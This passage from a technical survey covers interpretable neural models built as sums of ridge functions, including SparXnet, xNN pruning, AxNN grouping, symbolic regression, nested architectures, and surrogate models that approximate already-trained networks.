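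The PNAM uses penalties instead of strictly requiring the directions to be perpendicular. Phan and colleagues write the matrix T, whose rows are the directions, as Q₁ΣQ₂ᵀ, where Q₁ and Q₂ are rotations or reflections and Σ is zero off its diagonal. They penalise the distance of Q₁ and Q₂ from the identity matrix. This pulls each direction towards a single raw input, so the network mixes inputs only when the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

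This approach allows more directions than inputs. To predict a property of mathematical knots, Phan and colleagues used up to 64 directions for 17 inputs. But the analyst has to choose how strong the penalties are. If they are too strong, the model becomes sparse and inaccurate, and if they are too weak, the directions mix many inputs and become hard to interpret. The number of curves also grows with the number of outputs. The knot model predicts one of 14 classes and has a separate curve for each class and direction, so even with eight directions it has 112 curves.

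### Directions that select one input

Ledent and Liu (2025), in *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantees*, propose a model called SparXnet that has the same three stages as the xNN but restricts the directions much more. Each weight comes from a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

w_kj = exp(v_kj/T) / (exp(v_k1/T) + … + exp(v_kN/T)).

Training adjusts the numbers v_kj. The temperature T controls how evenly the weights are spread. For the numbers 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first input a weight of 0.99995. In one experiment, the temperature started high, so that the network would not settle on an input too early, and fell to 1% of its starting value during training.

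When one weight is almost 1, the subnetwork depends on a single raw input. SparXnet is then a generalized additive model that selects its own inputs, and it cannot represent the product x₁x₂. If the weights stay mixed, three subnetworks can represent the product:

x₁x₂ = 2(½x₁ + ½x₂)² − ½x₁² − ½x₂².

Even then, the model has no direction such as (1, −1), so it cannot represent sin(x₁ − x₂) exactly. It is best seen as an alternative to neural additive models rather than as a general additive index model.

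The paper's main theoretical result is a generalization bound, which limits how much worse the fitted model can be on new data than the best model of the same form. It assumes that no profile is steeper than some limit L. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of observations needed to keep this gap below ε grows as KL²/ε². This number depends only logarithmically on the number of inputs and not at all on the number of parameters in the subnetworks. A curve of limited steepness on a bounded interval cannot vary much between closely spaced points, so a moderate number of points describes it well, however large the subnetwork that computes it. For a general function of many inputs, the number of points needed would grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

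The bound is much more informative about this growth than about any particular dataset. With six subnetworks, ten inputs, 100,000 observations and all constants in the formula set to 1, the bound on the gap is more than 200, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible fit to the data, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

In simulations with one useful input and several irrelevant ones, SparXnet consistently selected the useful input and recovered its curve. On a credit dataset, Ledent and Liu used six subnetworks, two of which selected the loan's interest rate, so the model used five different inputs. A reader has to add the two interest-rate curves to see the full effect, which is simple when both subnetworks use the same raw input. However, Ledent and Liu warn that the softmax does not always settle on one input. A subnetwork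 may then combine several inputs, which can improve accuracy but makes its curve harder to interpret.

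## Pruning, grouping and nesting the parts

An xNN with ten inputs and ten subnetworks has ten curves and a hundred weights, which is a lot to read. An analyst can shorten this sum after training by dropping weak terms, adding up terms that use the same inputs, or replacing curves with formulas. A more radical option is to nest the weighted sums inside one another instead of adding curves.

### Dropping weak subnetworks

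The L1 penalties in an xNN push the multipliers of unneeded subnetworks towards zero, but gradient descent rarely makes them exactly zero. For example, a multiplier of 0.0003 that moves in steps of 0.001 jumps to −0.0007 and then back. Yang and colleagues therefore remove weak subnetworks in a separate step. They calculate each subnetwork's importance ratio, which is the absolute value of its multiplier divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the multipliers. They then keep the smallest set of subnetworks whose ratios add up to more than 95% or 99%, and set the other multipliers to zero.

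Here is an invented model with five terms. The last column assumes that the terms are uncorrelated.

| Term | Multiplier γ | Importance ratio | Running total | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 68.0% |
| B | −2.40 | 30.0% | 80.0% | 24.5% |
| C | 1.30 | 16.3% | 96.3% | 7.2% |
| D | 0.25 | 3.1% | 99.4% | 0.3% |
| E | 0.05 | 0.6% | 100% | 0.01% |

The 95% rule keeps A, B and C, and the 99% rule also keeps D. Dropping D and E removes nearly 4% of the total importance but less than 0.3% of the variance, so the 95% rule is conservative in this example.

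The 95% rule can fail badly when large terms cancel. For example, the product x₁x₂ can be written as 25(x₁ + 0.01x₂)² − 25(x₁ − 0.01x₂)², and a third term in x₃ added with a multiplier of 0.7. If the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, each parabola has a multiplier of about 7.5 in absolute value. The two parabolas together have 95.5% of the importance, so the rule drops the third term even though it accounts for about 82% of the function's variance. Requiring perpendicular directions rules out this pair, and the penalty on the multipliers discourages such pairs, but strongly correlated inputs can still produce large terms that cancel.

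After pruning, Yang and colleagues train the remaining subnetworks a little longer, with the directions fixed and both L1 penalties set to zero. They then recalculate the importance ratios and draw the plots. In the invented model, if A, B and C kept their multipliers, their ratios would become 52%, 31% and 17%.

Refitting also undoes the shrinkage caused by the penalty, which is usually small. For an uncorrelated term and a squared-error loss, the penalty lowers the multiplier by λ₂/2, or 0.0005 at the default setting. The main benefit is probably that the remaining curves can adjust to the removal of the others. The directions stay fixed, so if one shifted during training to compensate for a term that was later removed, its bar chart still shows that shift.

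### Adding up terms that use the same inputs

Pruning doesn't help much when a model has many terms that all contribute a little. This is common in ensembles, which add up the predictions of many small models. In *Adaptive Explainable Neural Networks (AxNNs)*, Chen, Vaughan and colleagues (2020) build such an ensemble in two stages. They first fit networks that add up one curve per raw input, then fit xNNs to whatever the first stage left unexplained. They keep the first stage fixed during the second because xNNs can also represent curves in single inputs, and those curves could otherwise move from the first stage into the second.

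In one version of AxNN, the xNNs start with 15 or 20 subnetworks each. Ten xNNs with 20 subnetworks and ten inputs would have 200 curves and 2,000 weights. To make such a model readable, Chen and colleagues choose a threshold and call an input active in a ridge function if its weight exceeds the threshold in absolute value. They add up the second-stage ridge functions with the same active inputs. In the first stage, they add up the curves for each input.

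Their illustration has three inputs and four networks. The first two networks are additive and contribute two curves each for x₁, x₂ and x₃. The other two are xNNs with two ridge functions each:

| Network | Direction | Active inputs at a threshold of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (0.9, 0.9, 0.01) | x₁, x₂ |
| 3 | (0.9, −0.9, 0.05) | x₁, x₂ |
| 4 | (0.08, 0.8, 0.8) | x₂, x₃ |
| 4 | (0.01, 0.8, −0.8) | x₂, x₃ |

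If c₁ to c₄ are the weights of the four networks in the ensemble, the ten ridge functions reduce to five parts:

- x₁: c₁g₁₁(x₁) + c₂g₂₁(x₁)
- x₂: c₁g₁₂(x₂) + c₂g₂₂(x₂)
- x₃: c₁g₁₃(x₃) + c₂g₂₃(x₃)
- x₁ and x₂: c₃g₃₁(0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.01x₃) + c₃g₃₂(0.9x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.05x₃)
- x₂ and x₃: c₄g₄₁(0.08x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.8x₃) + c₄g₄₂(0.01x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.8x₃)

A reader can view the first three as curves and the last two as heat maps. Chen and colleagues measure each part's importance as its variance divided by the variance of the prediction.

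Grouping also makes the parts more trustworthy. If g₃₁ and g₃₂ are parabolas whose sum is a product of two inputs, the separate curves are arbitrary, but a heat map of the sum shows how the model combines those inputs.

The curves for single inputs need careful interpretation because they include part of every interaction. Suppose the true function is x₁²x₂², with both inputs independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1. The average of each squared input is ⅓, so the best single-input curves are x₁²/3 and x₂²/3, apart from constants. The second stage then has to fit the remainder, (x₁² − ⅓)(x₂² − ⅓). The plots would show two parabolas and an interaction, although the formula is a single product.

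Chen and colleagues also consider leaving out the first stage. The result usually has fewer parts, but one linear ridge function can then combine the separate effects of several inputs and look like an interaction.

### What the threshold can hide

The threshold determines only which group a ridge function belongs to. The small weights remain in the calculation, so the five parts still add up to the exact prediction, but the part labelled "x₁ and x₂" also depends slightly on x₃. The size of this effect depends on the profile. For example, if the direction is (0.9, −0.9, 0.14) and the profile is t², then at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 the term varies between about 2.8 and 3.8 as x₃ goes from −1 to 1. A heat map of x₁ and x₂ would not show this variation. With many inputs, several weights just below the threshold could add up to a large hidden effect.

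Changing the threshold can also change the groups. At a threshold of 0.03, the second and third directions in the table have three active inputs, while the first and fourth still have two. Each pair of ridge functions is then split between two groups, and a reader would see a three-way interaction. At 0.85, the last two directions have no active inputs. Chen and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.15 and 0.3 and suggest trying several values, which is quick because the network doesn't need retraining. Rescaling a direction and adjusting its profile to match can also push every weight below the threshold without changing the predictions.

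One of Chen and colleagues' test functions includes the terms 2x₄x₅x₆ + x₅x₆x₇. AxNN grouped all four of these inputs into one interaction instead of two three-way interactions. This is probably because the two products combine into (2x₄ + x₇)x₅x₆, which has three factors and so can be written with only four cubes, each using all four inputs. Writing the products separately would take eight. The weight on x₇ in these cubes is half that on x₄, which fits the paper's observation that a higher threshold removes x₇ from the group. The merged group represents the function efficiently, but readers could take its label to mean a four-way interaction, which the formula doesn't contain. In another test, AxNN detected the two strongest interactions and missed two weak ones.

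### Replacing curves with formulas

Phan and colleagues go a step further with the PNAM and turn each curve into a formula. They prepare for this during training with the penalty that discourages mixing by pulling the matrices Q₁ and Q₂ towards the identity. For M directions and N inputs, it equals

√(2(M − tr Q₁)) + √(2(N − tr Q₂)),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each term is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the entries of the matrix and those of the identity.

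Suppose there are two inputs, Q₁ is the identity and Q₂ is a rotation. The penalty is 0.25 for a rotation of 10° and 0.49 for one of 20°. Even a little mixing therefore adds a noticeable penalty, as it would under an L1 penalty. Phan and colleagues also put L1 penalties on the directions and the multipliers.

The mixing penalty depends on the order of the inputs, which seems undesirable. It is zero only if the first direction uses just the first input, the second direction just the second, and so on. With eight directions and 17 inputs, only the first eight inputs can each have their own direction without a penalty. The PNAM still found the most useful input in the knot data, which was tenth on the list, but the penalty's dependence on order is a reason to check that the results hold when the inputs are reordered.

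After training, Phan and colleagues set weights and multipliers below chosen thresholds to zero. They can also rank the inputs by average absolute weight across all directions and remove the lowest. Because a small weight can feed a steep curve, this ranking is meaningful only if the curves have similar sizes. They therefore use another penalty during training to discourage very large curves.

When the PNAM sorted knots into 14 classes, the same two inputs ranked highest in all ten runs, and removing the top one made most of the predictions fail. The ranking was less reliable when the PNAM predicted the same property as a number. The torsion degree came second in four of the ten runs, but keeping it alongside the top input did not improve accuracy. Phan and colleagues recommend checking whether each retained input helps.

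The last step is symbolic regression, a search for a formula that matches given values. Phan and colleagues use the program PySR, which keeps populations of candidate formulas and repeatedly modifies and combines the best ones. They run it for one minute on each curve and limit each formula to a complexity of 30, where every operator, variable and constant counts as one. PySR fits the formulas to the subnetwork's curve, which it can evaluate without noise.

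Searching for several short formulas in one variable is much easier than searching for one long formula in many variables. Suppose a model has three inputs and two curves, and the formula for each curve combines five symbols by addition, subtraction or multiplication. Each symbol is either the variable or a constant. There are 14 ways to arrange the brackets, 3⁴ choices of operations and 2⁵ choices of symbols, which gives 36,288 candidates per curve, or about 73,000 for both. This counts equivalent formulas separately and ignores the values of the constants.

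There are 4,862 · 3⁹ · 4¹⁰, or about 100 trillion, candidates for a single formula with ten symbols, each of which is one of the three inputs or a constant. The actual difference is even larger, because a formula in the raw inputs has to include each weighted sum in full. Searching for the curves separately adds their numbers of candidates, while searching for them jointly roughly multiplies those numbers. The trained network also supplies each curve separately, so the program can evaluate a formula for one curve independently of the other.

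Symbolic regression with many variables is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Phan and colleagues say their method effectively bypasses this difficulty, but that is true only in a limited sense. The hard part is finding the directions, which the network has already done with no guarantee that they are good, and the result can only be a sum of ridge functions. A search over all formulas could find x₁/x₂, but their method would return a longer approximation. Phan and colleagues recommend dedicated symbolic regression programs for finding exact physical laws and describe their own use of symbolic regression mainly as pruning.

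For the version of the knot problem where the output is a number, Phan and colleagues reduced a network with eight directions and about 98,000 parameters to two curves and three inputs. One resulting formula has 52 constants and predicts about as well as the pruned network, but it is still very hard to read. Most of the constants come from repeatedly writing out the same two weighted sums, so two bar charts and two formulas in one variable each would be easier to read. A second formula for the same two curves, which also uses functions such as sines, was about equally accurate, so we learn nothing about how knots work by choosing one over the other. Mathematicians and DeepMind researchers had already written a formula for the same property with three constants, though it was less accurate on Phan and colleagues' test data.

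### Nesting instead of adding

Some functions need many terms because addition is the wrong way to combine their parts. The product of ten inputs takes 512 ridge functions, but you can also calculate it in nine steps by multiplying two inputs, then multiplying the result by a third, and so on. Each step has only two inputs, so it can be drawn as a surface or heat map. Zhang and Apley (2023), in *Interpretable Architecture Neural Networks for Function Visualization*, fit networks with this nested structure. These networks are not sums of ridge functions, although one version uses weighted sums in a similar way.

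Their original variable hierarchical structure separates one raw input at a time. For four inputs, it has the form

f = g₁(x₁, h₁), h₁ = g₂(x₂, h₂), h₂ = g₃(x₃, x₄).

The first plot shows f against x₁ and h₁, the second shows h₁ against x₂ and h₂, and the third shows h₂ against x₃ and x₄. In general, a function of d inputs needs d − 1 plots. A single network contains all the levels and learns them together, so that errors at one level don't build up through the others.

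The order of the inputs matters. If f = g₁(x₁, h₁), changing x₁ while holding the other inputs fixed can change the length or sign of the gradient with respect to those other inputs, but not the line it lies along. Zhang and Apley therefore calculate these gradients for each candidate and choose the input for which they are closest to parallel. They repeat this at every level before training the network.

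One example is a wave with the formula

f = x₁ sin(2πx₃/x₂ + x₄),

where x₁ is the amplitude, x₂ the wavelength, x₃ the position and x₄ the phase. The method separates the amplitude first. The top plot is a straight line in x₁ for any fixed h₁ and a sine curve in h₁ for any fixed x₁. The next plot shows that h₁ is the sum of the phase and a second hidden quantity, and the last that this quantity depends on position and wavelength. Someone who didn't know the formula could reconstruct most of it from these three plots.

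The disjoint active subspace hierarchical structure first combines the inputs into weighted sums v₁, …, v_p and then nests these in the same way. Each input can appear in only one weighted sum, so a reader always knows where to look for it. This structure needs p − 1 plots, with the weights printed below them. Zhang and Apley test it on a function of nine inputs:

f = [7 exp(−4v₃²) + v₂ − 1.5] · (v₁ − 0.3)²,

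where

- v₁ = x₇ − 1.5x₈ + 0.7x₉
- v₂ = 2x₄ − 1.5x₅ + 0.7x₆
- v₃ = 1.5x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃.

The method found the three groups without help. Its weights for v₁ were 0.667, −1.001 and 0.467, which are two-thirds of the true weights. The network reproduced 99.98% of the function's variance on new points. The whole function can be shown in two plots instead of the eight needed for separate inputs.

To read a prediction, one starts with the lower plot, which shows the square bracket as a function of v₂ and v₃. At v₂ = 0.5 and v₃ = 0, the bracket is 7 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 6. The upper plot shows f against v₁ and the bracket, and at v₁ = 1.3 it gives 6 · 1² = 6. The fitted plots use a different scale for the bracket, but the upper plot compensates for it.

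The upper plot also shows that the other six inputs have no effect when v₁ = 0.3. If an engineer could not control x₇, x₈ and x₉, the same plot would show how to set the other inputs so that f hardly depends on these three. No finite sum of ridge functions equals this function, because the exponential is multiplied by a square.

Nesting does not always reduce the number of plots needed. Zhang and Apley use the first structure to show (5x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 4.5)² in four plots. This is a single ridge function, so one curve and one bar chart would be enough.

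Nesting also has a more basic limit. Zhang and Apley state a theorem that any continuous function can be approximated as closely as one likes in the form g(x_j, h), whichever input comes first, where g and h are continuous and h depends on all the other inputs. With three or more inputs, this cannot be true as stated. Take

f = x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)x₃

with all inputs between 0 and 1, and separate x₁ first. The function equals x₂ when x₁ = 1 and x₃ when x₁ = 0, so the single number h has to keep track of both x₂ and x₃. Now follow h around the edge of the square of possible values for x₂ and x₃. Since h is continuous, it must have the same value at some pair of opposite points. Opposite points on the edge differ by 1 in x₂ or in x₃, but the nested form gives them the same prediction for every x₁. At one of the two points, the error must therefore be at least ½ for some x₁. A similar argument rules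 out close approximations that start with x₂ or x₃.

A weaker version of the theorem does hold. One can divide the values of the other inputs into tiny cells and give each cell its own value of h, which keeps the error small everywhere except in narrow gaps between the cells. But such an h would be impossible to read. The same function is easy to write as a sum of ridge functions:

f = ¼(x₁ + x₂ − x₃)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂ + x₃)² + x₃.

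The two approaches therefore suit different functions. Zhang and Apley acknowledge that h can be too complicated for some choices of the first input, but they report that at least one choice worked well for every real function they considered. They check the accuracy of every fitted network on new points before relying on its plots.

These were mostly simulations and physical formulas, where every combination of inputs within the chosen ranges makes sense and the network can train on as many points as needed. Zhang and Apley warn that models fitted to observational data are harder to visualise this way. When inputs are strongly correlated, large parts of each plot describe combinations that rarely or never occur in the data, so the model's values there are unreliable.

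## Approximating a model that has already been trained

Sums of ridge functions can also approximate an already trained model. Vaughan and colleagues suggest training an xNN on that model's predictions instead of the real outcomes, a technique called distillation. Distillation needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so the model can be a deep network, an ensemble of decision trees or anything else.

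Approximating a trained model is easier than fitting data. The model normally gives the same prediction whenever it receives the same input, so the target has no noise, and any scatter around a fitted curve is structure that the surrogate has missed. The analyst can also generate as many points as the computer can handle, so there is rarely a shortage of data like the one that spoiled the directions in Peng and colleagues' smaller simulation.

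Neural networks also supply gradients. The gradient of a sum of ridge functions is

g₁′(w₁·x)w₁ + … + g_K′(w_K·x)w_K,

which is a weighted sum of the directions. Each gradient therefore contains information about the directions that a single prediction does not. Ensembles of trees have no useful gradients, because their predictions are constant apart from sudden jumps.

### Fidelity depends on the choice of inputs

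A surrogate's fidelity, the share of the model's variance that it reproduces, can depend heavily on which inputs the analyst chooses for calculating it.

Suppose that the trained model computes

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂,

and that the analyst samples both inputs independently and evenly between −1 and 1. Each input has a variance of 1/3, and the product has a variance of 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. The three parts are uncorrelated, so the total variance is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/9 = 7/9. Averaging f over x₂ leaves x₁, and averaging it over x₁ leaves x₂. The best surrogate with curves in the raw inputs is therefore x₁ + x₂, which has a fidelity of (6/9)/(7/9) = 6/7, or about 86%.

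The missing seventh is the product, and adding the ridge functions ¼(x₁ + x₂)² and −¼(x₁ − x₂)² supplies it exactly. The straight lines can then move into the first parabola. With s = x₁ + x₂ and t = x₁ − x₂,

f = (s + ¼s²) − ¼t².

So two ridge functions reproduce all of the variance, while two curves in the raw inputs reproduce six-sevenths of it.

If the inputs range from −a to a instead, the fidelity of x₁ + x₂ is 6/(6 + a²). It rises to 96% for a = ½ and falls to 40% for a = 3, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed. A fidelity figure therefore means little without the input range.

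Correlation between inputs also affects fidelity. Suppose a model computes x₁x₂ from standard normal inputs with correlation ρ. The best sum of curves in the raw inputs is c(x₁² + x₂²) plus a constant, where c = ρ/(1 + ρ²). Its fidelity is 4ρ²/(1 + ρ²)², which is zero for uncorrelated inputs, 64% for ρ = 0.5 and 99% for ρ = 0.9. Fidelity is high when ρ is close to 1 because the two inputs are then nearly equal, so their product is close to the square of either one.

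The analyst can sample the inputs independently or draw them from real data. Independent sampling makes interactions and directions easier to distinguish, but it produces combinations that never occur, such as a five-year-old with thirty years of work experience, and the model's predictions for these may be meaningless. Sampling from real data shows how the model behaves on the kinds of inputs people use it for, but correlations between the inputs make different directions hard to tell apart.

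### What curves in the raw inputs leave out

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* measures this loss for real models. It tests several explanations, including the partial dependence curve, which is the model's average prediction as one input varies independently of the others. The sum of these curves is the best additive summary when the inputs are independent, but may not be when they are correlated. For the function x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.5 between the inputs, both partial dependence curves are flat, but a different pair of curves, one for each input, reproduces 64% of the variance.

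Across 13 real datasets and four types of model, the summed partial dependence curves reproduced 70% of the variance on new data. Multiplying each curve by a fitted constant raised this to 81%. Curves built from SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, reached 80% without the constants and 82% with them. About a fifth of the variance remained unexplained. Interactions probably account for much of it, and ridge functions with free directions could represent them. But the curves were not the best possible, so we can't tell how much a sum of ridge functions would add.

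The paper also simulated inputs with correlations of 0.85. The summed curves then reproduced only 54% of a neural network's variance, and rescaling them raised this to about 81%. The curves probably did poorly because partial dependence averages over combinations of inputs that rarely occur, where a network's predictions can be far too high or too low. The paper did not test this explanation.

Other researchers keep the raw inputs and add separate terms for interactions. *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models* (Kohler, Rügamer and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's prediction function with a sum of simpler functions, each of one or more inputs. It fits these with neural additive models, then adjusts them so that the functions of single inputs capture as much of the model's behaviour as possible. In the example, this would give the lines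 x₁ and x₂ and a surface for x₁x₂. The paper applies the method to predictions of the biological condition of streams around Chesapeake Bay. *midr* (2025), an R package, fits a similar surrogate by minimising the share of the model's variation that the surrogate fails to reproduce. The analyst chooses the maximum number of inputs that can interact in one term. A best solution always exists but may not be unique, so these surrogates also have the identifiability problem.

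A few queries can show whether curves in the raw inputs could ever be enough. *The Quadrilateral Loss* describes a test that takes two points and swaps the value of one input between them. With two inputs, the test calculates

Q = f(x₁, x₂) − f(z₁, x₂) − f(x₁, z₂) + f(z₁, z₂).

If f is a sum of curves in the raw inputs, everything cancels and Q is zero. For f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ and the points (1, 1) and (0, 0), the interaction term x₁x₂ makes Q = 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1. With more inputs, the model is additive exactly when Q is zero for every pair of points and every swapped input. The test also works for networks made of flat pieces, such as those with the ReLU activation, max(0, t). A test based on second derivatives would miss the interactions in these networks because those derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

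Some of the interactions in a trained network may hardly matter for its accuracy. In the paper, penalising Q while training networks on Californian house prices removed 91% of the interaction and raised the squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. A surrogate of a network trained without the penalty would still have to reproduce those interactions to reach high fidelity.

### Fidelity in practice

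Vaughan and colleagues left it to future work to study how much predictive performance an xNN loses as a surrogate. In *Learning outside the Black-Box* (2020), Crabbe, Zame and colleagues tested a similar surrogate on trained models. Their method, Symbolic Pursuit, applies projection pursuit to a model's predictions. Each profile is a Meijer G-function, from a large family that includes exponentials, logarithms, sines and many less familiar curves. For each new term, the method tries five branches of this family, keeps the best fit, and then refits the earlier terms.

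They trained a neural network and a support vector machine on five small datasets. To fit the surrogate, they queried each model at blends of the training points, a compromise between using only real data and sampling every input independently. They measured fidelity on points that neither the model nor the surrogate had seen. The table gives averages over five random splits of each dataset. "Accuracy" is the share of the variance in the real outcomes that the original model explains.

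| Dataset | Network: accuracy | Network: fidelity | Network: terms | Vector machine: accuracy | Vector machine: fidelity | Vector machine: terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.179 | 0.964 | 1–2 | 0.331 | 0.904 | 1–2 |
| Yacht | 0.426 | 0.978 | 1–2 | 0.555 | 0.973 | 1–3 |
| Boston | 0.681 | 0.952 | 1–3 | 0.740 | 0.984 | 1–3 |
| Energy | 0.926 | 0.988 | 1–2 | 0.928 | 0.985 | 2–3 |
| Concrete | 0.538 | 0.988 | 1–3 | 0.676 | 0.971 | 1–5 |

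The fidelity is above 0.95 in nine of the ten cases, and 48 of the 50 surrogates have at most three terms. These results are encouraging, but the models were easy to approximate. Crabbe and colleagues used the default settings of the scikit-learn library, which give the network a single hidden layer of 100 units. Such a network is already a sum of 100 ridge functions, so the experiment shows that a few terms can replace many similar ones but provides little evidence about deep networks.

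Several of the models had also learned very little. The wine network explained only 18% of the variance in the real outcomes, and a single ridge function was enough to imitate it in four of the five splits. Such a model may be close to linear. The results don't include a linear surrogate for comparison. Its fidelity, which *Faithful to What?* calls the "linearity score", would have shown how much the curves and extra directions contributed. The energy data provide the best evidence, because both models predicted well there and one to three terms still reproduced almost all the variance in their predictions.

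A surrogate with high fidelity was sometimes less accurate than the model it approximated. On the concrete data, the surrogate of the vector machine had a fidelity of 0.971 but explained 62% of the variance in the real outcomes, while the vector machine itself explained 68%.

Surrogates without free directions can also be accurate. *When stakes are high* (2020) approximated boosted ensembles of decision trees with generalized linear models. These reproduced 90% of the variance on average over six datasets, 15 percentage points more than ordinary linear surrogates did. The models and datasets differ from those of Crabbe and colleagues, so the figures don't show which kind of surrogate is better.

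Formulas for the profiles were less helpful than one might hope. Crabbe and colleagues give an example of a two-term surrogate for the wine network in which neither profile could be written with familiar functions, so they approximated both with short polynomials near one particular wine to see which inputs mattered there. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) also objects that Meijer G-functions may not lead to simple expressions. But each profile depends on one weighted sum, so a reader can look at its plot and ignore the formula.

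### Directions from gradients

Symbolic Pursuit still has to search for each direction. If the model supplies gradients, an analyst can narrow the search beforehand with the average gradient outer product,

M = the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the sampled inputs,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient, written as a column. The entry of M in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes in x_i and x_j. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span the directions in which the model varies most, which engineers call the active subspace. Constantine and colleagues used this matrix to count the weighted sums in physical laws. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces its use in statistics back to Härdle and Stoker in 1989.

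Suppose that a model with ten inputs computes x₁x₂. Its gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0, …, 0). If the inputs are independent and evenly spread between −1 and 1, the average of x₁² and of x₂² is 1/3, and the average of x₁x₂ is zero. The top-left corner of M is therefore

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1/3 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1/3 |

and every other entry is zero. M shows that the function depends only on x₁ and x₂. But its two non-zero eigenvalues are equal, so every direction in the plane of x₁ and x₂ is an eigenvector. The matrix finds the plane and gives no reason to prefer (1, 1) and (1, −1), or any other pair, within it.

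The problem remains when the eigenvalues are unequal. For x₁ + x₁x₂, the gradient in the first two inputs is (1 + x₂, x₁), and M has eigenvalues 4/3 along x₁ and 1/3 along x₂, but no sum of curves in the raw inputs equals this function. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, the eigenvectors happen to be (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the function is a sum of ridge functions along those directions. Eigenvectors of M can always be chosen perpendicular, and must be perpendicular if their eigenvalues differ, whereas the directions in a sum of ridge functions can be at any angle to each other.

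M can still narrow the search for directions. If a model has fifty inputs but M has only three large eigenvalues, the search can stay within the three-dimensional space spanned by their eigenvectors. Choosing a direction of length 1 then means choosing two numbers instead of 49. This reduction disappears if the model has many terms whose directions together span the whole input space.

M has recently become popular in research on how neural networks learn. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports that, in trained networks, the matrix WᵀW formed from a layer's weights W is roughly proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to that layer's inputs. The paper turns this observation into an algorithm called the recursive feature machine. The algorithm fits a kernel machine, which predicts from the similarity between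 inputs, then calculates M and uses it to change how much each direction counts towards similarity. It repeats these steps with the new measure of similarity. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) notes that people commonly use the square root of M instead. The algorithm has been applied to tabular prediction and to monitoring and steering AI models. None of these uses requires individual ridge functions, so people don't have to separate the directions within the plane identified using M.

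### Directions from second derivatives

A single ridge function is quick to recover from queries because its slopes give its direction. *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Two Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2019) describes the usual approach, which is to estimate the slopes by changing each input slightly, then trace the profile by querying the function at points along that direction.

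A sum needs more information because its gradient mixes the directions. Fornasier, Vybíral and Daubechies (2018), in *Robust and Resource Efficient Identification of Shallow Neural Networks by Fewest Samples*, separate them with higher derivatives. The second derivatives of a sum of ridge functions form the matrix

g₁″(w₁·x)w₁w₁ᵀ + … + g_K″(w_K·x)w_Kw_Kᵀ.

Each w_kw_kᵀ has rank one, so all its rows are multiples of a single row. At different points x, the same K matrices appear with different multipliers. An analyst can therefore collect second derivatives at several points and look for the rank-one matrices among their linear combinations.

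Take x₁³ + (x₁ + x₂)³. Every combination of its second-derivative matrices has the form

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | α + β | β |
| x₂ | β | β |

where α comes from the first cube and β from the second. A non-zero 2-by-2 matrix has rank one exactly when its determinant is zero, and here the determinant is (α + β)β − β² = αβ. So either β = 0, which gives the direction (1, 0), or α = 0, which gives (1, 1). The method recovers both directions even though they are not perpendicular.

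Searching for rank-one combinations of second-derivative matrices cannot recover the ridge directions of x₁x₂. The function's second-derivative matrix is the same everywhere, with zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, so every combination is a multiple of that matrix. Multiplying it by c gives a determinant of −c², so no combination has rank one. We should expect this, because many pairs of parabolas describe the product equally well.

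Fornasier and colleagues also use whitening, a change of coordinates that makes the directions almost perpendicular. This works only if the directions are linearly independent, so there cannot be more terms than inputs. Estimating second derivatives also requires very accurate queries. If the analyst moves the inputs by 0.01, an error of 0.000001 in each prediction can become an error of 0.01 in a mixed second derivative.

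Other methods work only for ReLU networks because they rely on kinks, which smooth profiles don't have. A ReLU unit has a kink where its weighted sum plus its shift crosses zero, and the network's gradient jumps there by a multiple of the unit's direction. An algorithm can find the kinks and compute the units' directions from the jumps.

### Directions from a frequency search

*Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition* (Liu, 2025) gives an algorithm that handles a much wider range of profiles and allows more terms than inputs. The algorithm uses the Fourier transform, which expresses a function as a combination of waves such as cos(y·x) and sin(y·x). The frequency vector y points in the direction in which the wave varies, and a longer y means a shorter wavelength.

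A ridge function varies only along its direction w, so the waves that make it up all have frequency vectors on the line through zero and w. For example, sin(3x₁) + sin(2x₁ + 2x₂) has the frequency vectors ±(3, 0) and ±(2, 2). The Fourier transform of a sum of K ridge functions is therefore concentrated on K lines, and finding these lines gives the directions. To ensure that the transform exists, Liu multiplies the function by a wide bell curve that fades out far from zero. This blurs each line into a narrow tube.

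Searching the whole space of frequencies would take far too long, so the algorithm determines the coordinates of a frequency vector one after another:

1. Choose random perpendicular axes.
2. Lay a fine grid over the first two coordinates, leaving out the area around zero, where all the lines meet.
3. For each pair of values on the grid, try a range of values for the third coordinate. Keep a value only if the function has substantial Fourier weight near frequency vectors that start with these three coordinates.
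4. Continue in the same way until all the coordinates are known, dropping any candidate that runs out of Fourier weight.
5. Divide each remaining frequency vector by its length to get a direction.

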